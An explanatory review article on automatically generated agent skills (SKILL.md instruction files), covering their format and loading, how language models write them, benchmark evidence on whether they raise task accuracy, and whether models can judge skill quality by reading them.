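# Automatically generated agent skills: what models say makes them good and what raises task accuracy

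## What agent skills are, how models write them and how their effect is measured

An agent skill is a short document of instructions that a language-model agent reads before or during a certain kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or adding up a company's invoices. Experts in the field write some skills, and language models write others, often for their own later use. A skill is good if an agent completes more tasks with it than without it. A model can also judge a skill's quality just by reading it, but that judgment may not match the agent's results.

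An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a spreadsheet library. The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, describes the tools to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output and controls what else enters the model's context (the text available to the model at a given moment). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and harness together as the agent. That definition is useful here because the harness also determines how a skill appears to the model.

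### The format

On disk, a skill is a folder that holds a file with the name SKILL.md. The file opens with a header, which gives a name and a description, and the instructions follow. Here is an invented example:

```
---
name: invoice-totals
description: Adds up supplier invoices in an Excel workbook and
  writes the totals to a summary sheet. Use when a task asks for
  sums or balances from invoice data.
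---

# Invoice totals

1. List every sheet and print its first ten rows before editing.
2. Find columns by their header text, never by position.
3. Treat blank or non-numeric amounts as missing and count them.
4. Compute totals in Python. Write numbers, not formulas, to the
   sheet "Summary".
5. Reopen the saved file and check that every total is a number.

For workbooks with several currencies, read references/currencies.md.
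```

The official definition of the format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only a name (at most 64 characters) and a description (at most 1,024), and sets no rules for the form of the body. It recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates. Real skills are longer than the invented one. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) gives a median SKILL.md length of 1,678 tokens in centralised collections and 1,114 in repositories for personal use. A token is a word or a piece of one, so these documents are roughly a thousand words long.

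*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of skills on GitHub, the code-hosting site, by function. Its workflow category covers steps, checks on the result, recovery from errors, and the form of inputs and outputs. The invoice skill has steps and one check (step 5), but no advice on what to do if the check fails.

*SoK*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories of past events. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. A plan breaks down one task, and the agent discards it afterwards. A memory records what happened, while a skill records how to act and stays available for later tasks of the same type.

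### How a skill reaches the model

Harnesses commonly load skills in stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) calls progressive disclosure. At startup the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's context. This uses about 100 tokens per skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole body of that skill's SKILL.md file into the context. Scripts and reference files stay on disk until the agent needs them. With the invoice skill, the model would at first see only the header. It would read the five steps once a task called for invoice totals, and open the currency notes only for a workbook with more than one currency.

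*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes several ways of loading skills. OpenCode has a dedicated tool for opening them, while Pi shows the model an index and leaves it to open the file with the ordinary reading tool. The study also lists one harness, mini-SWE-agent, with no support for skills. In each staged arrangement the model chooses whether to open the skill, and even excellent instructions have no effect if it doesn't. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitSkills* that no compiler or type checker verifies this choice, and that a vague description may leave a skill unselected.

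Some experiments put the full text of the skill in the prompt, which separates the effect of the instructions from whether the agent finds them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* whenever there is exactly one skill, and add a note that it is an optional aid. When there are several, the model has to list and open them with tool calls. Staged loading is closer to everyday use, and a gain under one arrangement may not carry over to the other.

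### Origin and scale

Anthropic introduced the format on October 16, 2025, and released it as an open standard on December 18. Jiang and colleagues trace the underlying idea to cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which formalised memory for procedures decades ago, and, among language-model agents, to Voyager, which played Minecraft and saved its solutions to new tasks as reusable code. Anthropic's simpler format is a plain text file that any harness can support. Products that now support it include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Agent Skills, the standard's website.

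The number of public skills has grown quickly. SkillsMP, a website that indexes skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 of them on June 6, 2026 (*Skills Are Not Islands*, 2026). *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP listed over 4 million by November, while the marketplace ClawHub had more than 85,000 and the collection SkillNet had more than 500,000. These totals include many duplicates. Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found 1,877,981 distinct texts among them.

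Over a third of the revisions that Wang and colleagues traced in 3,159 skills carry the signature of an AI agent or a bot. The true share of machine-written revisions could be higher, since text that a person copies from a chat window has no signature.

### Three ways a model produces a skill

A *curated skill* is one that people who know the domain wrote or selected. A *generated skill* is one that a language model wrote, and it is *self-generated* if the same model then uses it. The information available to a model when it writes a skill strongly affects what the skill can contain.

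**From a topic or a task instruction alone.** A user asks for a skill on a topic such as reconciling invoices, and the model writes one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method in which an agent read a task's instruction, explored the working environment only as far as necessary, and wrote skills for that type of task without solving it. The skill comes mainly from the *model's prior*, meaning what the model would write about the topic without an expert's document or any results. If the model wrongly believes that a certain file stores lengths in millimetres, this method may leave the error uncorrected.

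Models can write skills from past attempts at tasks. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, including its commands, their output and the final result. The *extractor* is the model that reads a collection of trajectories and writes a skill based on them. The *target* is the model that uses the skill. The extractor and target may be the same model.

Huang, Xu and colleagues built a deliberately simple version of this route. The target first works through half of the available tasks, and its successes and failures go into a common pool. The extractor reads each trajectory separately and notes up to three reusable patterns, each either a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. It then repeatedly merges the notes in groups of ten, removing duplicates and generalising, until one set remains. The extractor turns that set into one skill of at most 3,000 characters,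 which the target uses on the other half of the tasks. Because the skill was written without these *held-out tasks*, it cannot score well on them merely by repeating answers.

Even this plain procedure reflects opinions about what makes a skill good, since its prompt instructs the extractor to prefer broad, non-obvious patterns and to leave out specific file names, error messages and programming calls. Anthropic recommends an informal variant in which users working with Claude, its family of models, ask it to record successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill.

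A model can **rewrite an existing skill**, perhaps one written by an expert. It may have evidence to work from, such as a list of tasks on which the old version failed, or it may have only the text and its own view of how to improve it. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examines the case without evidence, in which a model rewrites an expert's skill for up to thirty rounds and then uses the result.

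The routes can be used in sequence. For example, a developer might ask a model to draft a skill from the topic alone, let an agent use it for a week, and then have a model revise it using the agent's trajectories.

### The skill effect

Measuring a skill requires a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. Most experiments in this field use a *verifier*, a program that checks the agent's final result, not how sensible its approach looked. For the invoice skill, the verifier could open the saved workbook and compare each cell in the summary sheet with the known total.

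The agent then attempts the same tasks under two conditions, once with the skill and once without. SkillsBench is the best-known test with this paired design. The *skill effect*, written Δ, is the difference:

Δ = accuracy with the skill − accuracy without the skill

Suppose an agent attempts ten invoice tasks three times each, which makes 30 runs per condition. If 12 runs pass without the skill (40%) and 15 pass with it (50%), the skill effect, Δ, is +10 percentage points. The agent passes 25% more runs in relative terms, but Δ is always the difference in points. If only 9 runs (30%) had passed with the skill, Δ would have been −10 points. A negative Δ is called *negative transfer*. With only 30 runs per condition, a gap of three passes in either direction can easily be luck.

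Some studies also report a normalised gain, which divides Δ by the agent's failure rate without the skill. In the example, the agent failed 60% of its runs without the skill, so a gain of 10 percentage points is a normalised gain of about 17%. This helps in comparing a weak agent with a strong one that has little room to improve.

Huang, Xu and colleagues write the effect as Δ(E, M, D), where E is the extractor, M the target model and D the domain of tasks. The same skill document may have a different effect if the target model, the tasks or the harness changes. A claim that a skill is good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which agent uses the skill and for what tasks.

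### Three kinds of self-description

Running tasks under two conditions takes time and money, and asking a model for its opinion is cheap. The opinion can take three forms.

Models can state *general criteria* for a good skill. Huang, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to list seven marks of a good skill without showing it any skills or results. Its list included clarity and completeness. A list made this way is a *plausibility rubric*. A *validated rubric* may look similar, but it contains only criteria that researchers kept because they were associated with higher skill effects.

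Another is a *verdict on particular skills*. The model, acting as an *LLM judge*, reads two skill documents and a sentence about the kind of task, then predicts which document will produce better performance. If researchers have already measured Δ for both, they can check whether the verdict is right, and guessing would be right half the time.

A model may also have an *expectation about its own skill*. It could state this as a forecast, for instance that the new skill will raise its pass rate by ten points. More often nobody asks for a forecast, and the expectation is only implicit in what the agent does, such as loading a skill it wrote for the next task or replacing an expert's version with its own rewrite. Experiments on rewriting can show whether this reliance is justified, but not what the model would have predicted if asked.

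A model that does one of these well may not do the others well. It could list sensible criteria but fail to apply them to two documents. It could also judge other authors' skills well but its own badly, because a model that writes a false belief into a skill may well still hold that belief when it reads the skill.

Criteria, verdicts and expectations also have different uses. Criteria go into the prompts that tell models how to write skills. Verdicts help to choose among the millions of skills already in circulation. Chen and colleagues propose a selection procedure in which an agent reads each candidate skill and grades its capabilities as low, middling or high. They acknowledge that this procedure underrates briefly written skills, and that no benchmark yet links the chosen set of skills to success on the task. Expectations determine whether a self-written skill is used without being tested.

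A developer can delete a bad criterion from a prompt or replace an unreliable judge with test runs. Misplaced confidence in a skill the agent wrote itself is harder to notice, because once the agent loads the skill for every task, there are no runs without it to compare against.

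## Whether generated skills raise task accuracy

Skills written by people who know the domain usually raise an agent's accuracy, often by a wide margin. Model-written skills have had mixed results. In three of the main tests, a model wrote the skill before any agent had attempted the tasks, and the average effect was either close to zero or clearly negative. Accuracy rose in two other tests. In one, the model could study earlier attempts and their results. In the other, the researchers had picked tasks that the agent almost never completed unaided.

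### Skills written before any attempt

For the current version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested curated skills on 87 tasks with 18 model-harness configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a skill effect of +16.6 points. All 18 configurations improved, from +4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to +25.7 for GLM 5.1. One task is to identify flood-prone sites from river-flow records. Without the skill, agents improvised statistical rules and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with the skill, which specifies the probability distribution that US government hydrologists use for this task.

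The average comes from good skills on tasks that call for them. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks and rejected those that agents could solve without procedural guidance. They also took the skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale, so a typical skill from a public collection may well help less.

For the self-generated skills, an agent that had not solved the task wrote them with the help of skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. A fresh agent then attempted the task in a separate session, with only the new skills. Three configurations went through this procedure:

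| Configuration | No skill | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with none. Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same tasks, so there was room for improvement.

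The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Each configuration is missing between three and eight of its 261 self-generated runs, but even if every missing run had passed, the gaps would shrink by about three points at most. Claude Code also ran at a higher effort setting in the self-generated condition than in the baseline, which more likely helped than hurt. A bigger complication is that, in an audit of selected runs, agents on Codex and Gemini CLI often never opened the generated skills, so the text of those skills couldn't have misled them. The losses therefore reflect the whole procedure of writing skills and then working with them, and are weaker evidence about the quality of the text.

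The loss was smaller in the first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, where the agent wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task in the same session. The average effect across five configurations was −1.3 points, ranging from −5.6 (GPT-5.2) to +1.4 (Claude Opus 4.6). Curated skills added 16.2 points on average in the same version. Li and colleagues changed the models, the task set and the procedure between versions, so the cause of the larger loss in the later version is unclear. Splitting writing and solving into separate sessions may have contributed, because a fresh agent gets only the document and not everything else the first agent noticed while writing it.

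*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used a simpler design that put the full text of the skill before each task, so the results did not depend on whether the agent opened it. The model answered once, without tools or the ability to run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. It could research the subject first, but nobody edited its drafts or chose among several. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, 14 for each skill.

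Each skill had a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang tested models with the full skill, with three shortened versions that left out some of these parts, and with no skill. Huang ran everything three times, for 7,560 runs in total. Models passed 68.3% of the tasks without a skill, 67.5% with the full skill, and between 67.3% and 68.5% with the shortened versions. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign that a useful part of the skill was offsetting a harmful one.

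Another 1,512 runs used a control document with almost the same length and layout as the real skill, but about setting up office supplies. Models passed 66.9% of the tasks with the control document. Their pass rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with the data-science skill (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4). The skill made the input about four and a half times as long as the task alone.

The effect varied among the four kinds of work. Without a skill, models already passed 97.6% of the reporting tasks and 88.9% of the query tasks, so they had little room to improve. They had more room in data cleaning, but the full skill lowered their pass rate from 57.1% to 50.8%. In one case, the task instructions were to fill in missing ages with the median, but the model followed the skill's reference notes, which recommended copying the previous value down the column, and failed. Huang tried adding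 a sentence saying that the task takes priority over the skill. This fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which a model had passed without the skill and failed with it, but it also caused eight new failures where the model had passed both with and without the skill.

This study can't rule out a small benefit. The interval for the full skill compared with no skill runs from −3.8 to +2.0 points, and only 17 of the 56 tasks had a baseline between 30% and 80%, where a gain or loss is easiest to detect. The study had no expert-written skill for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a good skill would have raised scores on these tasks. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old as of late 2026.

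Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in the finance benchmark *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested agents on twelve kinds of investment work, such as building a portfolio within a client's limits or checking a company's accounts for signs of manipulation. Programs scored each answer from 0 to 1, often with partial credit. The experiment covered nine models and 17,820 runs, but the main analysis excludes Phi-4, which used up its allowed turns on every task. The other eight models averaged 0.366 without a skill and 0.528 with a curated skill, so the tasks could register an improvement. With skills they wrote for themselves just before answering, the models averaged 0.371, a gain of 0.005 with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.002 to +0.011).

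Still, that contrast exaggerates how much better experts are at writing instructions. The curated packages included tested Python programs and financial tools, whereas the agents wrote only documents for themselves. When Bek and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the expert documents alone added 5.6 points on a 100-point scale and the tools alone added 19.5. The complete package added 16.2, less than the tools alone. Self-written documents should be compared with the expert documents alone, which makes the gap in written advice about 5 points, not 16. Even that gap may overstate the experts' advantage, because the benchmark's developers wrote the curated packages specifically for these tasks.

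Self-written skills added 3.4 points in risk management (interval 1.8 to 4.9), but their effect in the other two areas, portfolio construction and company analysis, was indistinguishable from zero. Agents had at most twelve turns per task, and writing and reloading a skill used some of them. An agent that wrote a skill once and used it for a hundred tasks would not spend those turns each time.

### Skills distilled from earlier attempts

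In the experiments described so far, the writer had at most a topic, a task and a look at the files. SkillLens, a project by Huang and colleagues at Fudan University, Microsoft Research and Shanghai Jiao Tong University (not the Huang of the data-science study), gave the writer records of completed work. It uses the simple procedure described earlier, which takes notes on each trajectory, merges them repeatedly and produces one skill for the target. The team kept the procedure simple so that differences in the results would reflect the extractor's ability rather than clever engineering.

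The extractor receives the outcome of each attempt, so it can learn from failures. Suppose the agent in the invoice example wrote formulas into the summary sheet, and the verifier, which reads only stored values, found blank cells. The extractor could then note that an agent should compute totals first and write plain numbers. A model that wrote the skill from the topic alone might omit this advice, because a formula is a sensible way to add up a column.

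The extractor keeps advice from successes separate from warnings from failures while it merges its notes. It combines them only in the last step, synthesis, which produces a document covering recommended approaches, common pitfalls, when to use the advice and how to check the result.

The experiment paired each of five extractor models with each of six target models on five sets of tasks, for a total of 150 combinations. The models came from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen families. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, was only a target because it couldn't reliably follow the extraction format. The effect of each combination is an average over three test runs.

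| Task set | Work | Average effect | Largest gain | Largest loss | Effects below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | chores in a simulated home | +0.5 | +7.5 | −3.5 | 14 of 30 |
| SpreadsheetBench | spreadsheet editing | +3.6 | +14.7 | −3.5 | 4 of 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | +2.1 | +4.7 | −1.6 | 4 of 30 |
| SEAL-0 | questions that need web searches | +2.3 | +10.7 | −5.7 | 10 of 30 |
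| BFCL-v4 | multi-step tool calls | +2.9 | +8.1 | −4.3 | 5 of 30 |

Accuracy rose in 112 of the 150 combinations (75%), stayed the same in one and fell in 37 (25%). The average effect across all combinations was about +2.3 points. The exact split is uncertain because 17 of the effects are within one point of zero, too small to tell from three test runs whether the skill helped or hurt. Each combination was also tested with only one skill document, and the same extractor might have written a better or worse one on a second try.

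In 25 of the combinations, the extractor and the target were the same model, so the skill was strictly self-generated. Those skills raised accuracy by about 2.4 points on average, almost the same as the rest, though five of the 25 lowered it. Models can evidently benefit from skills they wrote themselves, so self-authorship alone probably didn't cause the losses on SkillsBench.

Models that were good at the tasks were not the best at writing skills for them. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy without a skill (37.2%), but its skills helped least, adding an average of 1.7 points across the six target models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved only 25.0% of the tasks on its own, but its skills added an average of 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from a skill it had distilled from its own attempts and 14.7 points from the skill Flash-Lite distilled from the same attempts. Across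 all five task sets, skills written by the lighter models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, helped most, adding an average of about 3.1 points each, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The quality of the attempts from which a skill is drawn also affects accuracy. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write skills from five pools of attempts, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, and tested them on three of the task sets. Pools containing only failures produced the worst skills on all three. Mostly successful attempts worked best for software repair. In the simulated home, a pool with many failures worked best, perhaps because failed attempts there show which actions the simulator rejects. In a separate test on SpreadsheetBench, a skill drawn from GPT-5.4's attempts improved the accuracy of all six target models, while one drawn from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's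 accuracy by two points.

The main SpreadsheetBench experiment used a simple harness in which the model writes Python scripts. Huang and colleagues repeated part of it with the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, using four targets and three extractors. The average effect fell to +0.4 points. Seven of the twelve combinations gained, four lost and one did not change. With these three extractors, GPT-5.4 gained an average of 6.6 points under the simple harness but only 0.7 under Codex. Its accuracy without a skill was 37.2% under the simple harness and 53.5% under Codex. The commercial harness may already supply some of the habits that the skill teaches, such as inspecting a file before editing it. This test covers only one task set, but its conditions are closer to those in which people use skills.

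### Tasks that agents fail without help

The largest gains from generated skills come from Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, each in several versions with different data or numbers, for a total of 100 instances. A model writes skills from the task's instruction and one example instance. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on all the instances, so the skills have to work for more than the example. Six models from the Claude and Gemini families wrote skills by four methods:

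- **One-shot:** the model writes the skills in a single pass.
- **Self-feedback:** the model writes the skills, attempts the task with them, reviews its own trajectory and revises once.
- **Teacher feedback:** after a failed attempt, the model puts questions to a teacher model that can see the human-written skills. The teacher gives hints without revealing the text. This happens up to twice.
- **Skill creator:** the model follows a procedure adapted from Anthropic's skill-creator, with stages for analysing the task, investigating edge cases, writing and checking.

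The agent solved 10.2% of the instances without a skill and 74.5% with human-written skills. Averaged over the six writers, the methods reached 30.4% (one-shot), 31.1% (self-feedback), 27.5% (teacher feedback) and 27.3% (skill creator). Every pairing of method and writer beat the no-skill baseline on average. The best pairing, one-shot with Sonnet 4.6, reached 38.8%, about 45% of the way from the no-skill score to the score with human-written skills.

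The low baseline was deliberate, as Zhong and colleagues kept an instance only if the agent passed at most five of ten attempts without a skill and at least one attempt with the human-written skill. As a result, the agent scored zero without a skill on 13 of the 20 tasks, where a bad skill can't lower the score and any success counts as a gain. This doesn't account for the whole effect, because on the other seven tasks the agent averaged 29% without a skill, and the four methods averaged between 35% and 42%.

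Generated skills could sharply reduce accuracy on tasks that the agent sometimes solved without them. The agent solved 40% of the travel-planning instances without a skill and between 3% and 17% with generated ones. On a task about organising messy files, its accuracy fell from 33% to 14% or less. Zhong and colleagues suggest that fixed instructions hinder the agent on open-ended tasks and help most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow.

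As in SkillLens, more capable models didn't reliably write better skills. The mid-sized models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhong and colleagues describe a task about earthquakes and tectonic plate boundaries. Opus wrote a skill that hard-coded the Pacific plate and one map projection, so it failed when an instance concerned another plate. Sonnet's skill searched the data for the relevant columns. One example can't establish a general tendency, but it shows how a skill can fit the instance its writer saw too closely to work on others.

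A third of the human-written skills included scripts for the agent to run, compared with about 1% or less of the generated ones. Scripts may account for part of the human advantage here, since much of the gain from curated skills in finance came from tools, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this separately.

The evidence on feedback is less clear than one paper's summary suggests. The paper concludes that outside feedback leads to real improvement, while a model that revises alone drifts away from good procedures. This conclusion rests on a side experiment in which Sonnet 4.6 wrote and revised skills over four rounds. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. With teacher feedback, it rose steadily through the fourth round. The experiment covered only one writer and three office tasks, with 17 instances in total. The teacher could also see the human-written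 skills, so its hints contained expert knowledge as well as information about what had failed.

In the main experiment, with all six writers and 20 tasks, self-feedback did slightly better on average than teacher feedback, but results varied widely between writers. Teacher feedback was the best of the four methods with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, at 34.0% for both. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached only 17.8%, compared with 38.0% for self-feedback. The solving agent also used a smaller share of the skills written with a teacher (60%) than of the one-shot skills (71%), so some of the teacher's help went unused.

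These comparisons between methods are noisy, and most results come from a single attempt per instance. When Zhong and colleagues ran one instance of each task three times, the four methods scored between 25.8% and 30.3%, with standard deviations of 13 to 17 points, so their order could easily change in another run. Human-written skills scored 80.0% in the same check, a gap far too large for chance to explain.

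### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in what the writer had to work from and in how well agents did without a skill:

| Study | What the writer had | Accuracy without a skill | Effect of generated skills | Effect of expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | task instruction and working files | 36.0–46.8% | −11.5 to −8.1 | +18.2 to +24.8 |
| Huang | type of work, with research allowed | 68.3% | −0.8 | not tested |
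| Bek and colleagues | the task about to be solved | 36.6 (mean score out of 100) | +0.5 | +16.2, with tools |
| Huang and colleagues | past attempts with their outcomes | 13.7–87.6% | +2.3 on average | not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues | task and one example, sometimes feedback | 10.2% | +17.2 to +20.9 | +64.3 |

A high baseline explains only part of the pattern. In the data-science study, it limited how much any skill could help with the query and reporting tasks. But on SkillsBench and in finance, agents had plenty of room to improve, and expert packages raised their accuracy while self-written ones did not. A lower baseline also does not guarantee a larger gain. On SpreadsheetBench, Qwen3.5-9B started at 13.7% and gained an average of 1.5 points from generated skills, while GPT-5.4 started at 37.2% and gained 9.7.

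Task selection affects the size of the gains more strongly. If researchers keep only tasks that an agent nearly always fails, a skill with a few correct hints can raise accuracy a lot, while a harmful one can't lower it much. The gain of roughly 20 points in SkillLearnBench therefore doesn't predict how a generated skill would affect an agent that already succeeds half the time.

The material a model writes skills from may plausibly explain the modest gains in SkillLens. A model that writes from its own prior knowledge mostly repeats what the solving agent already knows, and may add rules that conflict with the task. Attempts with known outcomes can reveal facts that the model lacked or had wrong, such as how a simulator responds or which values a verifier reads. But this comparison is between studies that used different tasks, models and harnesses.

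SkillLearnBench doesn't fully fit this explanation. Its one-shot writers had no past attempts to study, just like those in SkillsBench, and 17 of its 20 tasks are adapted from SkillsBench. Yet their skills raised accuracy by 20 points, while self-generated skills on SkillsBench lowered it. The selection of hard tasks accounts for some of this difference, and the solving agent's use of most of the skills it received may also contribute. Letting the writer attempt the task and review its own work added only 0.6 points over one-shot writing. But that writer had to judge for itself what had gone wrong, whereas the extractors in SkillLens were told which attempts had succeeded, so the outcome of an attempt may be more useful to a writer than the rest of the record.

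A direct test would have the same model write skills for the same tasks with no attempts, with attempts alone, and with attempts plus their outcomes, then run all the skills in the same harness. None of the five studies did this. The newest models they used to write skills were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Later models may write better skills, but in both studies that compared several skill-writing models, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how much its skills helped.

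## Whether a model can pick the better skill by reading it

A user who has found several skills for the same work can test them all, which takes time, or ask a model to read them and choose. In the most direct trial of asking a model, a strong model chose the better skill about as often as chance would. When one skill was much better than the other, the model usually chose the worse one. Other researchers report that scores computed from a skill's text do predict how much it helps, but their sample included skills they had deliberately weakened, and spotting a damaged skill is probably easier than ranking several sound ones.

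### A choice between two skills

Huang and colleagues used skills from their SkillLens experiment, so they already knew how much each one helped. They paired skills that different extractors had distilled from the same target's attempts at the same tasks. The judge, GPT-5.4, received the full text of both skills and one sentence about the domain, for instance that the agent writes Python code to edit Excel files and must put correct values in certain cells. It had to choose which document would produce better agent performance. The prompt included neither criteria for a good skill nor the name of the model that would use it.

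The test covered 151 pairs of skills whose effects differed by more than 0.5 points. GPT-5.4 voted nine times on which skill in each pair was better, and the majority vote counted as its answer. The two skills appeared in random order in case the model tended to choose the first one. Taking nine votes reduces random variation in the answer, but it can't correct a preference that affects all nine.

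The two spreadsheet skills mentioned earlier, from which GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 and 4.3 points, show why the choice can be hard. The better one, written by Flash-Lite, warns against writing formulas, which the test environment doesn't recalculate, and recommends deleting rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers don't shift. The other, written by GPT-5.4, recommends working out exactly what the task requires, choosing the simplest suitable method and editing as little as possible. Both sound competent. The first helps more mainly because of how the test environment handles formulas, and a reader who doesn't know that could easily prefer the second.

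The judge chose the better skill in 46.4% of pairs, and in 15.8% of those with a gap of at least 5 points. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| True gap between the two effects | Pairs | Correct choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 but under 5 points | 132 | 67 | 50.8% |
| 5 points or more | 19 | 3 | 15.8% |
| All pairs | 151 | 70 | 46.4% |

The overall result of 46.4% on 151 pairs could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would land at least this far from 50% about four times in ten, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 54%. Huang and colleagues call the result "worse than chance" on the project's website, but in their paper they more accurately call it indistinguishable from random.

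If a model chose at random and independently in each of the 19 pairs with a large gap, it would get three or fewer right about once in 450 attempts. But the pairs share skills, so the choices aren't independent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target, for example, the two spreadsheet skills by GPT models lowered accuracy, while the three by other models raised it by 5 to 7 points. These skills form six pairs with a large gap, and a model that consistently preferred the GPT skills would get all six wrong. Chance would therefore produce a result this poor much more often than once in 450 attempts.

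The judge probably saw pairs from only three of the five task sets: household tasks, spreadsheets and software repair. In the published table of effects, about 261 pairs across all five sets differ by more than 0.5 points, well above the reported 151. The three sets alone give 153, of which 20 have a gap of at least 5 points. One of those 20 gaps is exactly 5 points, so rounding could explain the small mismatch with the reported counts. Spreadsheets account for 18 of the 20 large gaps, so the 15.8% figure is mostly a result about spreadsheet skills.

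If the judge prefers skills written by its own model family, that might explain much of the reversal. Fifteen of those 20 pairs compared a skill by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini with one by a Gemini or Qwen model. The GPT skill was worse in 12 of the 15, so a judge that always chose it would be right only three times. Confirming this would require a breakdown of the votes by the model that wrote each skill, so for now it is a guess.

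Errors in the measured effects could also lower the judge's score. Each effect comes from only three test runs, so when two skills differ by just over half a point, the worse one can easily measure as better, and even a perfect judge would miss some pairs. This might hide a modest ability to judge pairs with small gaps, but it can't explain failure on pairs with large gaps, where the measurements are more reliable. The labels also contain some signal, since GPT-5.4 reached 73.8% on the same pairs when given three specific criteria, which came from comparing skills in the same experiment.

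The test gives good reason not to rely on GPT-5.4's unaided choice between two working skills. The stronger claim, that skills that read better tend to perform worse, is based on about 19 overlapping pairs and one judge. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and later models may do better.

### Scores that do track measured effects

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillEval* that a skill's text predicts its effect well. Their method uses the numbers that a model computes internally while reading the skill, rather than asking the model for its opinion.

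A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called a vector. If documents differ in one property, such as how precisely they name commands and file formats, their vectors may differ in a consistent direction. Han and colleagues looked for such a direction for each of six properties:

- **Trigger clarity:** the description makes clear when to use the skill.
- **Content consistency:** the instructions match the description.
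- **Technical specificity:** the skill gives concrete commands, parameters and file names.
- **Workflow integrity:** the steps lead from input to output without gaps.
- **Input and output explicitness:** the skill specifies formats, fields and units.
- **Failure awareness:** the skill covers common errors and how to recover from them.

For each property they assembled pairs of documents, one strong (d⁺) and one weak (d⁻). Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, read both. For most properties, they averaged the vectors from an intermediate layer over the relevant part of the text, which gives one vector h(d) per document. The score then takes three steps:

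m = average over all pairs of [h(d⁺) − h(d⁻)], minus the component that tracks document length

b = m / ‖m‖

score(d) = h(d) · b

The vector m points from the weak documents towards the strong ones. Dividing m by its length, ‖m‖, gives the direction b. The product h(d) · b measures how far a new document lies along that direction. Han and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the training documents average zero. The procedure always gives a document the same score and doesn't require generating an answer.

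Among 518 documents kept out of training, half of them weak, the strong ones had average scores above zero and the weak ones below zero for all six properties. Han and colleagues then compared the scores with skill effects on SkillsBench tasks, using Codex with GPT-5.5 and three runs per condition. They fitted a straight line to predict the effect from the score for five of the properties, leaving out trigger clarity because it has less to do with how well the agent carries out the task. Predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.779 to 0.787, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

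The published correlations combine strong and weak skills, and many of the weak ones are seriously defective. To make a skill inconsistent, Han and colleagues kept its description but replaced its instructions with those of an unrelated skill. For other properties, a model reordered steps that depend on each other or deleted the warnings. Suppose strong skills add around 20 points and defective ones add nothing. A score that only separated the two groups would correlate strongly with the effect, even if it were useless for choosing among the strong skills. A separate correlation for the strong skills would show whether the scores help with that choice.

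Mixing the groups probably isn't the whole explanation, because the five properties differ in how well they separate strong documents from weak ones. The specificity score ranks a strong document above a weak one at least 97% of the time, while the workflow score does so only 70% of the time. Yet both correlate with the effect at about 0.78. If each score measured a different part of what makes a skill good, the correlations should differ, and combining the scores should improve the prediction. But using all of them lowers the correlation to 0.716. Most of the scores' predictive power may therefore come from something they have in common, though it's unclear what.

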